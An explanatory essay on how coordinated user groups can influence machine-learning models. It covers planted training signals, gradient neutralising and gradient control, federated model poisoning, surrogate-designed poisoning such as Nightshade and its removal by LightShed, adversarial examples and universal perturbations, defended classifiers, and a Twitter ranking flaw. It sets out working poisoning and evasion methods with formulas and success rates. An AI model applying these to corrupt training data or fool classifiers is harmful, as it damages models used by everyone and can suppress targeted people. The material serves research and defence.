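Fans don't have complete song statistics, so Baumann and Mendler-Dünner repeated the rare-song strategy with approximate ones. A group with 1% of the playlists achieved about 30% of the amplification it got with complete statistics when it could also see 1% of the remaining data, and more than half when it could see 10%. Public stream counts worked better. With scraped Spotify counts for 2024, the same group achieved over 85%, even though the playlists dated from 2010 to 2017. A group with 0.1% of the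 playlists achieved about 50%.

Pooling therefore helps small groups least, although they need it most, because the strategy that relies on pooled counts alone works only for groups of about 1,000 playlists or more. Smaller groups depend on the rare-song strategy, which requires outside information about other users' data. Neither strategy uses the model's parameters. Changing the model's settings made little difference to the results, but the strategy became less effective when training stopped early, as the planted dash did.

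As in the résumé experiment, the members are a random sample of users. Real fans of one singer probably have similar playlists, and this might affect which sequences they can reach.

### What the members' records cannot show

Pooled records have two limitations. The first is that a group's members may differ from everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who campaign against SUVs probably own few of them, so their pooled records would contain little about the cars they want to affect. Adding more people of the same kind reduces random error but not this bias.

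The second thing pooled data misses is what other groups are about to do, because members' original records describe the platform before anyone has altered anything. Karan and colleagues studied two groups planting signals at once. Their résumé experiment follows that of Hardt and colleagues, with members inserting a character every 20 words and changing a label, but each group has its own character and target.

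In one version, both characters were already in the data but rare, with fewer than 30 occurrences in 25,000 résumés. The groups did not interfere with each other, and small groups even did slightly better when the other group was also active. In another version, the groups undermined each other, even though they used different characters and wanted different labels. Neither character appeared in anyone else's résumé, which should have been ideal under the bound for planting because the signal had no competition.

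The probable cause is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Karan and colleagues found that it treated the two unseen characters as identical, so the model received one signal with two contradictory labels. Any very rare character carries this risk, because a tokenizer with a limited vocabulary may represent different characters it doesn't recognise in the same way. A group that picks its symbol only for rarity is likely to have this problem.

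The other combinations fit this explanation. Two groups that deliberately used the same character for different labels also harmed each other, while two that used different characters for the same label lost almost nothing. Across the experiments, a group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could fall to about 25% when a second group also acted. Some loss is unavoidable if the model can't tell the signals apart, because each test résumé has only one top label and the two groups' success rates therefore can't add up to more than 100%.

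A group can sometimes win such a conflict by being larger. With the two unseen characters, one group did better at equal size, and the other needed almost twice as many members to succeed. Karan and colleagues do not explain why the first group had the advantage. With the two rare but familiar characters, both groups reached nearly full success once they were big enough.

Checking how the tokenizer represents each character would have prevented the accidental clash, and this requires access only to the tokenizer, not the model's parameters. The check wouldn't help two groups that had knowingly chosen the same symbol, and a group that doesn't know the other exists has no reason to look for a conflict.

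### Promoters and demoters of films

Karan and colleagues also studied film recommendations, using the MovieLens 100k dataset of ratings and a model that represents each user and each film by a list of numbers. They sorted the users into ten clusters by taste and formed groups of 10, 20 or 50 people, drawn either from one cluster or evenly from different clusters. Each group picked the ten films its members rated highest, then changed its ratings of them to the maximum to promote them or to the minimum to demote them. The researchers measured how many users had these films in their top ten recommendations, compared with no action, and repeated each simulation 100 times.

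The size of a group mattered much more than how similar its members were. Similarity had little effect on promoters, but demoters did worst when they all came from the same cluster. These results don't necessarily contradict the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that small, homogeneous groups get their members to cooperate more easily, because the simulation assumes that everyone cooperates. A group's composition also changed which films it targeted, so the effect of similarity on its influence is hard to isolate.

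Two groups that both promoted films helped each other, as did two groups that both demoted them. When one group promoted and the other demoted, each made the other less successful. These effects appeared even though the researchers had chosen clusters as far apart as possible and the groups selected their own films. Members could not have predicted the effects from their own ratings.

### Guarantees when several groups act

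*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extends the planting bound to any number of groups by subtracting a penalty for competition. For an optimal classifier, the penalty is the total size of the groups with a different target, divided by this group's own size and multiplied by the largest share of any other group's altered data that contains this group's signal. If a group has 1% of contributors, groups with other targets have 2% in total, and a tenth of their altered records contain its signal, its guarantee falls by 20 percentage points. If all their altered records contain the signal, the penalty is 200 points and no guarantee is left.

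A group can't compute this penalty from its own records. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) combines the penalty with the finite-sample method of Gauthier and colleagues and examines what a group can still guarantee if it knows only part of what the others are doing. For each altered record, the group's own weight has to exceed the opposition from outsiders, the net opposition from other groups and the sampling error. Another group adds to the net opposition if its data support a rival label, reduces it if they support the same label, and has no effect if they don't include the record.

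Suppose five equal groups together make up 10% of contributors. If they all plant the same label on the same records, they count as a single group of 10%, apart from some extra sampling error. If their signals never overlap, each has to succeed with its own 2%. If they plant different labels on the same records, none gets a guarantee, however large the total, unless outsiders' data already favour its label.

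Battiloro and colleagues consider three levels of knowledge about the other groups:

- In the worst case, a group knows only an upper limit on the others' combined size and has to assume that they all oppose it. It can then get a guarantee only if it outweighs all of them together. Small groups with the same goal would each conclude that they have no guarantee, even if they are certain to succeed jointly.
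- With some idea of what the others might do, a group can replace their actual strategies with an average over the possible ones. This gives an estimate and not a guarantee, because the real strategy may conflict more than the average one does.
- In the best case, the platform or a trusted intermediary publishes one combined figure for each relevant record, which shows how strongly the other groups support or oppose the label. A group can use this figure without learning who the others are or what each of them is doing.

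A platform that wants to keep its model unchanged has little reason to publish such figures. An intermediary would need the groups' trust, and it could also warn two groups if they had chosen the same signal.

Simulations by Battiloro and colleagues show how much agreement on the label matters. Four groups that together made up 40% of a population of 500,000 altered the same records. When the groups were about equally large, their average guarantee was 97% if they all wanted the same label and almost zero if they wanted different ones. When they agreed but one group was far larger than the rest, the average was 25%, partly because each group counted equally and the three small ones, which had too few records for reliable estimates, were counted as failures.

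These guarantees apply to an idealised classifier, so the researchers also trained ordinary models on synthetic records and US census data that two groups had altered. They compared each group's actual success with its guarantee in 60 configurations. With gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, success was at least as high as the guarantee every time. With logistic regression, a simpler model, it fell short in two configurations, both using synthetic data to which the model was poorly suited. In roughly 30% of the configurations, the guarantee was so weak that no result could have contradicted it.

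The two groups in this test made up 30% of all contributors. The freelancers who planted a dash needed less than 0.5%, so groups of a realistic size will often be able to succeed but unable to prove beforehand that they can.

Gauthier and colleagues allow ε/(1 − ε) for imperfect classifiers, as Hardt and colleagues do. Battiloro and colleagues also find this allowance too small in general and give 2ε as the safe margin. They keep ε/(1 − ε) by using a stricter definition of an imperfect classifier, which requires it to be optimal for a mixture of the training data and a fraction ε of arbitrary data.

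### When members make mistakes

A group can also get in its own way. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, treat the members who misunderstand the plan as though they were a second group with a different strategy. If a share α₁ of all contributors follow the instructions, a share α₂ get them wrong, and the classifier is optimal, the mistakes lower the guarantee by

(α₂/α₁) · V · G

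V is the share of the mistaken members' résumés that contain the correct signal anyway, and G is the largest lead that a wrong label has among those résumés. Mistaken members who use the wrong character, so that V is zero, add nothing to the group's effort, but those who use the right character with the wrong label work against it.

The researchers tested several kinds of mistake on the résumé classifier, using 20,000 résumés for training. Members were supposed to insert an opening brace every 20 words, but some used another character, chose arbitrary places, or did both. Misplacing the brace did less damage to the group's success than using another character in the planned places. Wrong characters did more damage when members chose them from the tokenizer's whole set than when they all chose from the same four. With enough members, the group succeeded despite any of these mistakes.

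Mistakes in the labels were more serious. For a group of 0.5% of contributors, success fell from nearly 100% to below 60% at high error rates when mistaken members used both a wrong character and a random label. A group of this size was fairly robust when they used a wrong character but the right label.

The formula does not predict this difference, since a résumé with the wrong character doesn't contain the signal and shouldn't matter whatever its label is. The difference probably arises because a real network generalises, and may treat a question mark every 20 words as similar to a brace every 20 words. A member who used the wrong character with the right label would then help the group a little, while one with a random label would interfere with the model's training, in a milder version of the conflict between the two unseen characters.

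Recruiting more people can therefore backfire. Karan and colleagues report that a group with 0.25% of the résumés and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. Out of 20,000 résumés, the smaller group had about 45 correct examples and 5 faulty ones. The larger group had about 60 correct examples, but its 40 faulty ones outweighed that advantage.

The researchers chose these mistakes to resemble honest misunderstandings, but they note that infiltrators could also produce faulty data. Someone who wanted to do damage would choose the wrong label deliberately rather than at random. A group that already pools its members' data can partly remedy this by collecting the altered résumés before anyone submits them and checking the character, its position and the label. It still has to trust members to upload the version it checked.

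## What does sight of the model's parameters add for a group that acts on training?

A group that plants a symbol can ignore the platform's parameters, because it wants the model to learn only one association. Other groups may want a different model. Freelancers might object to how a platform treats career breaks, foreign degrees and part-time work, and changing this would affect thousands of parameters at once. Hardt and colleagues analyse two strategies for such groups. In both, the group chooses a complete set of target parameters, θ*, and tries to steer the platform's training to it. The closer the deployed parameters are to θ*, the greater the group's success.

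### Cancelling the gradient at the target

The first strategy, gradient neutralising, is for models with a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl and has a single lowest point. Logistic regression has a convex loss, but deep networks generally don't. The theory assumes that the platform finds the lowest point, where the gradient averaged over all the training data is zero. The group therefore has to make this average zero at θ*.

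Let a be the size of the base data's gradient at θ*. Members submit data whose gradient at θ* has size b and points in exactly the opposite direction. The two cancel when

αb = (1 − α)a

so the critical mass is at most a/(a + b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the group needs at most 10% of contributors.

Suppose a platform suggests the same hourly rate, θ, to all its freelancers. Its loss for a freelancer who charges z is ½(θ − z)², which has the gradient θ − z, so the best θ is the average rate. Freelancers outside the group charge $40 on average, and the group wants the platform to suggest $41. At θ* = 41, the base gradient, which comes from the freelancers outside the group, is 41 − 40 = 1. Members who report a rate of $50 contribute a gradient of 41 − 50 = −9. The critical mass is the share of members at which the weighted gradients cancel, which is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The average of 90% at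 $40 and 10% at $50 is $41.

A group of 5% would raise the suggestion to $40.50, half of what it wanted. In general, the remaining distance is at most (a − α(a + b))/μ, where μ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves (1 in this example). This bound shrinks steadily with each new member.

The value of a is small if θ* is nearly as good for the base data as the model the platform would otherwise have chosen. A small group can therefore get a slightly different model, but it would need many more members to get a radically different one. The value of b depends on what data members can submit. If the platform rejects rates above $45, b falls to 4 and the critical mass doubles to 20%.

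When a model has many parameters, the members' gradient must also point in the right direction. Hardt and colleagues show how to achieve this for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. The gradient in these models is the features multiplied by the prediction error, so members can choose features that point the right way and a label below the model's prediction. If members can't change their labels, those with unsuitable ones can submit features that are all zero, which contribute nothing to the gradient. Real résumés are less flexible, since a word like "backup" can't appear a negative number of times. A group might therefore need several kinds of résumé whose gradients average out to the right direction.

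None of these calculations uses the platform's current parameters. The group needs the form of the model, the loss function and the base gradient at θ*, which it could estimate from pooled data. Seeing the parameters can replace some of that estimation. If the platform published its current suggestion of $40, members would know what outsiders charge on average without asking anyone. With more complicated models, members could learn less about the data from the parameters.

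The current parameters, θ0, matter more to a group that wants a better model but has no particular one in mind. Suppose members agree on a utility function u(θ) that scores possible models, and want to raise the score by U. They can move the model from θ0 in the direction in which u rises fastest. If u is convex, a distance of U/‖∇u‖ is enough, where ‖∇u‖ is the size of the utility's gradient at θ0. The base gradient is zero at θ0, and in a smooth loss it grows by at most some amount β per unit of distance, so a is at most βU/‖∇u‖. With β = 1, ‖∇u‖ = 2 and U = 0.2, a is at most 0.1, and a group with b = 0.9 again needs at most 10%. To carry out this plan, members must know or estimate θ0.

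### Steering the training step by step

In a deep network, a zero gradient at θ* doesn't ensure that training ends there, because the loss has many low points and the platform may settle in another one. The second strategy, gradient control, has the group intervene at every training step. At each step, the group looks at the current parameters θ and submits data with the average gradient

−((1 − α)/α) · g₀(θ) + ξ(θ − θ*)

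Here g₀(θ) is the base data's gradient at θ, and ξ is the strength of a pull towards θ* (not the rarity of a signal, as in the planting formula). In the platform's average, the members' gradient has weight α and the base gradient has weight 1 − α. The first term cancels the base gradient exactly, which leaves αξ(θ − θ*). The platform then takes its usual step of size η against the gradient, and Hardt and colleagues' proof follows from the result:

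θ_new − θ* = (1 − ηαξ)(θ_old − θ*)

Every step removes the same fraction of the remaining distance. If ηαξ = 0.1, the distance after 22 steps is 0.9²², or about 10%, of what it was.

In the hourly rate example, ηαξ = 0.1 for a group of 10% with η = 0.5 and ξ = 2. When the platform's suggestion is $40, members report $42, which moves the suggestion to $40.10. They then have to report $42.80 to move it to $40.19. As the suggestion approaches $41, their reports approach $50, the same as under gradient neutralising. For a simple average, members would reach $41 sooner by reporting $50 from the start. In a deep network, the base gradient can change direction during training, so a fixed report may not work.

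The strategy works only if members can see θ at every step, change their data in response, and know the base gradient at θ. Data must also exist that produce the gradient in the formula. To cancel the base gradient, the group's data must produce a gradient (1 − α)/α times as large, which is 9 times for a group of 10% and 99 times for a group of 1%. A group can use a weaker pull toward θ* if it takes more steps (at ηαξ = 0.001, removing 90% of the distance takes about 2,300 steps). It can't reduce the cancelling in the same way, because whatever remains of the base gradient also moves the parameters. Hardt and colleagues therefore conclude that a group can reach θ* if the base gradients are small all the way from θ0 to θ*.

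Members also can't stop once the model reaches θ*. The base gradient there usually isn't zero, so without them the platform's next step would move the model away again.

The platform may also limit the members' gradients. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers gradient control on platforms that train with differential privacy, which usually caps each example's gradient and adds random noise. A cap would restrict small groups most, because their members each have to contribute the largest gradients.

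Hardt and colleagues prove that both strategies work under these assumptions, but their résumé experiments test only planting. A real group would also have to find θ*, a step that planting a dash doesn't require. For a large network, the group would probably have to train its own model to behave as members want, and then hope that the base gradients on the way there are small.

### Federated learning

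Participants in federated learning see the model during training because the platform sends them its current parameters before each round. Their devices then compute updates, which the platform averages. A keyboard app could learn to predict words this way without collecting what people type.

Seeing the parameters meets the first condition for gradient control and helps with the second. If the platform takes a plain average and members know the step size, they can work out the average update from the change in the parameters between rounds. They can then subtract their own updates to get everyone else's average. But this average is from the previous round, and the platform may select other devices for the next.

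The third condition doesn't apply to a participant who modifies the software on her device, because she can return any numbers she likes, whether or not any data would produce them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls this model update poisoning. Suppose nine participants each send an update of 1 for some parameter and the tenth sends 91. The average is 10, so one participant has moved the parameter ten times as far as the others intended.

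Platforms can replace the average with a statistic that is less sensitive to extreme values. The median of those ten updates is still 1, and so is the trimmed mean, which is the average after dropping the highest and lowest values. Researchers call these methods Byzantine-robust, after the Byzantine model of distributed systems, in which faulty participants may send anything.

These methods were weaker than their designers had claimed. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) treated the choice of harmful updates as an optimisation problem and tested the resulting attacks against four robust methods on four real-world datasets. The attacks substantially increased the models' error rates. The researchers also adapted two defences against poisoned data. One worked in some cases, but neither was a general solution. A possible reason for the robust methods'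 weakness, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, is that their mathematical guarantees rest on assumptions that often don't hold in practice.

An attack that raises the error rate makes the model worse for everybody, which is rarely what a group of users wants. Such an attack is some evidence that participants can influence a model despite robust averaging, but it doesn't establish that they could bring the model to a chosen θ*. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests that narrowly targeted attacks may need fewer participants than attacks meant to do general damage. Researchers have also begun to drop the assumption that attackers work together. *XFED* (2026), for example, presents a non-collusive attack on robust federated classifiers.

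### Designing data on another model

Most freelancers upload their résumés to a platform that trains its model in private. They can still compute gradients on a surrogate, a model they hold themselves, and hope that data designed on it will also work on the platform's model. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) measured how much less often attacks succeed when the surrogate differs from the model under attack. In the paper's main comparison, the attackers attacked in the same way and altered the same number of images, and only the match between the two models varied.

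The attackers wanted an image classifier to mislabel one particular picture. They could alter each training image only slightly and couldn't change any labels. The most successful attacks used gradients to adjust images of one class so that a network's internal representation of them resembled that of the target picture. A classifier trained on these images would then tend to put the target in their class.

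In the first test, the platform took a network already trained on other images, froze it, and trained only a new final layer on 2,500 small pictures in ten classes. The attackers had altered 25 of the pictures. When the frozen network was the attackers' own surrogate, the best attack succeeded in 85% of 100 trials. When the platform used either of two networks with other architectures, the same attack succeeded in 8.5% on average. On a second dataset, with 250 altered images, success fell from 100% to 10.5%. Schwarzschild and colleagues call the condition with other architectures black-box, although the attackers have even less access than that term suggests, because they never query the platform's model.

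The 85% probably overstates how much seeing the parameters helps most groups, because the network the attackers inspected stayed frozen throughout training. When the platform trained every parameter from scratch on 50,000 pictures, 500 of them altered, that attack succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Witches' Brew, a different attack, averaged 26%. It succeeded in 45% of trials when the platform's network had the same architecture as the surrogate, and in 25% and 8% with two other architectures. Knowing the architecture can therefore help even when the final parameters don't exist yet.

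The platform's training procedure also matters. One attack, feature collision, succeeded 92% of the time in a setup close to the one its inventors had used. Its success fell to 51% when Schwarzschild and colleagues adopted ordinary training practices that were not meant as defences. They rescaled the images, cropped and flipped them at random, and used a more common optimisation method.

A group can recover much of the lost success by designing its data on several surrogates at once, because an alteration that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. The table shows the success of feature collision when the platform trained only the final layer on 2,500 pictures.

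| Altered pictures | One surrogate, platform uses the same network | One surrogate, platform uses a different network | Several surrogates, white-box test | Several surrogates, black-box test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 7% | 17% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 59% | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| 250 | 93% | 17% | 79% | 69% |

With 250 altered pictures, using several surrogates raised success in the black-box test from 17% to 69% and lowered it by only 14 percentage points in the white-box test. But 250 pictures are a tenth of the training data, equal to a whole class. With 50, success was low under every condition, so better surrogates did not make up for altering too few pictures.

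These experiments used small image classifiers, and the figures may not carry over to current models. Planting needs no surrogate, because members who control both the content and the label can directly state the association they want. Gradients are more useful to a group that can't change labels or must keep its changes inconspicuous, because they provide another way to link ordinary-looking data to the wrong category.

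### Nightshade

Artists whose pictures end up in training data without their consent are in this position. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for poisoning text-to-image models, which companies train on pictures and captions from the web, and proposes it as a deterrent against companies that ignore requests not to scrape. Its users cannot see the company's training process or the resulting model, but they have an open text-to-image model as a surrogate.

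The method benefits from the fact that most subjects make up only a small share of the training data. LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used dataset, has 600 million pairs of images and captions, but over 92% of its concepts each appear in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. A group that wants to corrupt the concept "dog" mainly has to counteract the pictures of dogs and related animals, and very little of the rest of the dataset.

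Shan and colleagues first tried a simple version of the attack that required no surrogate, pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. They trained one model from scratch on a million pairs. With 500 mismatched pairs in the data, human raters judged 82% of the model's pictures of the poisoned concept to be wrong, and with 1,000 they judged 98% to be wrong. They also updated three existing models, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new pairs, and the attack succeeded about 85% of the time with 750 mismatched pairs.

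Nightshade itself needs only about 100 images, for two reasons that call for different kinds of access. First, it makes the examples more consistent, so that they all push training in the same direction. It does this with captions that focus on the concept and cat pictures generated by the surrogate, which requires only the surrogate's outputs. Second, it hides the mismatch between picture and caption. It takes a real photo of a dog and uses the surrogate's gradients, which require access to its parameters, to make small changes until the network represents the photo much like one of the generated cats. A person still sees a dog that matches the caption.

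Generating the cat images takes only the ability to prompt a model, though Nightshade also uses the surrogate's text encoder to choose captions. The gradients serve mainly to hide the mismatch between image and caption. They don't seem to make the examples stronger by themselves. When Shan and colleagues adapted the image changes of Glaze, an earlier tool that protects an artist's style from imitation, they needed about 800 images, roughly as many as with openly mismatched pairs.

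The figure of 100 comes from tests in which the surrogate was a clean version of the model under attack. A similar situation can arise in practice, because companies often build a new model by continuing to train an old one. Several versions of Stable Diffusion were made this way, so artists could have used a published version as a surrogate for its successor. Shan and colleagues also report that Nightshade transfers well to other models, unlike the attacks on image classifiers. This may be because those attacks had to move a single picture across a classification boundary, while Nightshade shifts a whole concept.

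Larger datasets would require more poisoned images. In the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch, the number needed stayed at about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. A larger set of pictures usually includes more clean pictures of dogs, whereas more clean text doesn't compete with a rare trigger phrase. If 0.1% of pictures show dogs, as in LAION-Aesthetic, the updates with 100,000 new pairs contained about 100 clean pictures of dogs. An update with 100 million pairs would contain about 100,000, and 2% of that is 2,000. Many artists together could easily supply 2,000 images, though they would need to post more than that because no company scrapes everything.

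Artists who only want to make an unauthorised model useless don't all have to attack the same concept. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected prompts for dragons, and after 250 separate attacks on different concepts, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer generate meaningful images of anything. By contrast, groups that plant conflicting labels on the same signal interfere with each other.

### Removing the changes

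If someone puts the method into a free tool, thousands of artists can use the same surrogate without knowing anything about gradients. Companies can use the tool too, and LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, relies on this. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) explains that a company can run the tool on its own pictures to get pairs of clean and altered versions, then train a network on those pairs to recognise the difference.

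*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how LightShed uses that network. LightShed reconstructs the pattern a protection tool has added to a picture and computes the pattern's entropy, a measure of how varied it is. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as altered and subtracts the pattern. The reconstruction is accurate for Glaze and for changes like Nightshade's, even when several protections are combined or the picture is moderately edited afterwards. The changes are vulnerable because they are more regular than the pictures themselves, so the same paper explores less regular designs.

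Keeping the tool secret would stop a company from making its own pairs, but it would also make the tool hard for artists to share. Secrecy might not protect them anyway, since *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* reports that general-purpose image models can remove protections without training on pairs.

If a company accurately subtracts the added pattern from a Nightshade picture, it is left with an ordinary photo of a dog and a correct caption, which is what it wanted to scrape. A picture with an obviously wrong caption has no pattern to subtract, but the company can check for the mismatch and discard the pair.

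## What can a group do to a deployed model whose internals are public?

Members of a group that wants certain answers from a finished, published model can compute changes to their inputs on the same model that will process them. Artists who use Nightshade can't do this, so they have to hope that a company's next model will resemble the one on which they designed their pictures. In the toy classifier, an applicant could read the value of "backup" directly from the parameters, but only two words mattered there. The parameters are much more useful when an input has thousands of features, because they show how to combine thousands of changes that are each too small to notice.

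### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 features by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights have an average size of 0.1, and some are positive and some negative. Someone who can see them raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers every feature with a negative weight by 0.05. Each change adds only 0.005 to the score on average, but together they add

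0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 5

An input that was 3 points short of the label its owner wanted now exceeds the required score by 2, a gain of 5 points. With 10,000 features, equally small changes would add 50 points.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small changes to many features add up, which is why someone can make a model misclassify an input by altering it slightly. Even if no feature changes by more than 0.05, the total effect on the model's score grows with the number of features. Inputs altered this way are called adversarial examples.

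Someone who can't see the weights and picks each direction at random achieves very little, because most of the changes cancel out. If each of the 1,000 weights has a size of 0.1, random changes of 0.05 typically move the score by about 0.16 (0.05 × 0.1 × √1,000), and they are as likely to lower it as to raise it. Changes of the same size are about 30 times as effective when members can see the weights. Members only need to know whether each weight is positive or negative to choose which way to move each feature, though how much they gain depends on the sizes of the weights.

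A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, so members use the gradient with respect to the picture instead. Backpropagation, the method that platforms use to get gradients for the parameters in training, can also provide this one in a single backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε:

x_new = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

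J is the loss for picture x with its correct label y, so adding the change makes the correct label less likely. To get a particular label, a member would compute the change with that label in place of y, then subtract it.

On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits. Photographs need much smaller changes. In an example from *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a network correctly identified a photo as a robin with 98.23% confidence. The same method made the network choose a wrong category by changing each colour value by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255.

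The method works, but a later test cast doubt on the explanation for it. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that a network behaves almost linearly around any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by dividing the path from a picture to its adversarial version into stretches on which the network is exactly linear. The path crossed many such stretches, more than paths in random directions did. The gradient at the original picture therefore describes only the start of the path. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. A group with a copy of the model needs only computing time to do this.

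### One change that works on many pictures

With a linear scorer, the same change works on every input because the weights are always the same. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single pattern could also fool a network on most pictures, even though a network's gradient differs from picture to picture.

Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of sample pictures. If adding the current pattern to a picture doesn't change the label the model gives it, the algorithm finds the smallest further change that would and adds it to the pattern. If the pattern then exceeds a fixed strength limit, the algorithm reduces it to that limit. It keeps going through the pictures until the pattern changes the labels of enough of them.

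The researchers used 10,000 sample pictures to compute a pattern for each of six image classifiers, allowing each colour value to change by at most 10 steps out of 255. They then added each pattern to 50,000 other pictures. The pattern changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on the classifier.

One group member with access to the model and some technical skill can compute the pattern, and everyone else only has to add it to their pictures. If the pattern works on 84% of pictures, about 84% of members will get a different label, whether ten people use it or ten thousand. By contrast, the freelancers who planted a dash needed up to 125 résumés in the training data before the dash worked for anyone.

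A larger group can still help with the preparation, since the expert needs sample pictures and members can pool theirs. A pattern based on 500 pictures fooled GoogLeNet, one of the networks, on just over 30% of new pictures, compared with 78.9% for the pattern based on 10,000.

The results are less useful to a group that wants one specific label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label as a success, and their patterns pushed most pictures towards a few dominant labels that nobody had chosen. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) addresses this by optimising a single pattern to make pictures look like a chosen concept to CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text. It randomly transforms the altered pictures during optimisation, which makes the pattern less dependent on small local details.

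If the model is public, the expert could give members a program that computes a separate change for each picture. This usually works better than a universal pattern because the change is tailored to the picture. A universal pattern is more convenient when members can't run the model themselves, or when they need the pattern before the picture exists, as with a printed sticker.

Like Nightshade's changes, a fixed pattern is easier to remove once the group shares it, since the platform needs only one member's copy. The group could then switch to another pattern, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found several quite different ones for the same network. They also trained a network further on pictures containing patterns from a pool of ten. A new pattern computed on the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7%. But the group could compute that new pattern only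 if the platform published the retrained network too.

### How well defended classifiers hold

The networks in these experiments mostly had no defences. RobustBench, a public benchmark, lists an ordinary classifier that labels 94.78% of small pictures correctly but gets none right under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard combination of white-box and black-box methods that searches for a separate change to each picture and counts any wrong label as a success.

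The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the platform adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 defended models from RobustBench. The table shows the most robust model for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

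| Dataset | Largest change to each colour value | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps of 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps of 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps of 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 21% |

If 1,000 members each had a photo that the best ImageNet model labelled correctly, about 210 of them could get a different label by changing their photo in a way that nobody would notice. If they all used one shared pattern of the same strength, the number would probably be lower, because a shared pattern can't work better on a photo than the best change for that photo alone.

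RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024, and later work reports higher scores. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained very large models on web data and beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. Some of this progress may not carry over to new images. Many defended models are trained on synthetic images, and *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that the test images that benefited most had the closest matches among the synthetic ones. Training on only the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images could give about as much robustness as training on all of them.

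The defence also makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that defended models scored on average 8.5 percentage points lower on such pictures than ordinary models with the same architecture. A platform that rarely faces attacks may decide that the protection isn't worth the lost accuracy.

Anyone can download the parameters of some models. *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) tests its own defence against white-box attacks, but its claim that real-world attackers can't get white-box access is too strong for these models. Even with the parameters, a group may not know whether the platform has trained its copy further.

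All these scores apply only to small changes, which matter to a group that has to hide its actions. A group that doesn't mind visible changes has more options, and a model that resists small ones may still classify pictures very differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of defended classifiers strongly disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. They then showed the pictures to 17 other defended classifiers, not used to make them. Their labels matched the participants' choices 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The researchers had searched for difficult pictures, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary photos. But a group could search for such pictures too, and it wouldn't need the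 parameters, since the researchers used only the classifiers' outputs.

### Twitter's ranking code

Platforms sometimes publish the code that ranks content without publishing everything the code needs to run. This gives a group grey-box access.

Twitter, now X, put much of its recommendation code on GitHub on 31 March 2023. According to Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE*, some of the source code had already leaked. Security researcher Federico Andres Lois read the code and noticed that unfollows, mutes, blocks and reports lowered an account's reputation score, which made Twitter recommend the account less often. A coordinated group could therefore reduce someone's reach, and Lois pointed out that the target had no recourse.

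MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) added this to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities on 3 April. The US National Vulnerability Database's page, NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, rates such an attack as easy to carry out, with no special privileges needed and a high impact on availability. The entry has been labelled "disputed" since June 2023. Twitter regards letting these signals affect ranking as a deliberate design decision, not a vulnerability. This is partly reasonable, because many people blocking the same account is often good evidence that others won't want to see it. But no one can tell from the signals alone whether a thousand people blocked a spammer independently or agreed to silence a critic.

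According to the entry, attackers exploited the weakness in March and April 2023, but it doesn't include the number of accounts involved, the targets or how far anyone's reputation fell. The dates also make it hard to attribute the attacks to the release. Twitter published the code on 31 March, so anyone who acted earlier that month had either seen leaked code or didn't need it. People can guess that mass reporting hurts an account without reading any code. The code confirmed that several ordinary actions fed into one score. The entry covers only versions up to 31 March 2023, so it isn't evidence of how X ranks posts today.

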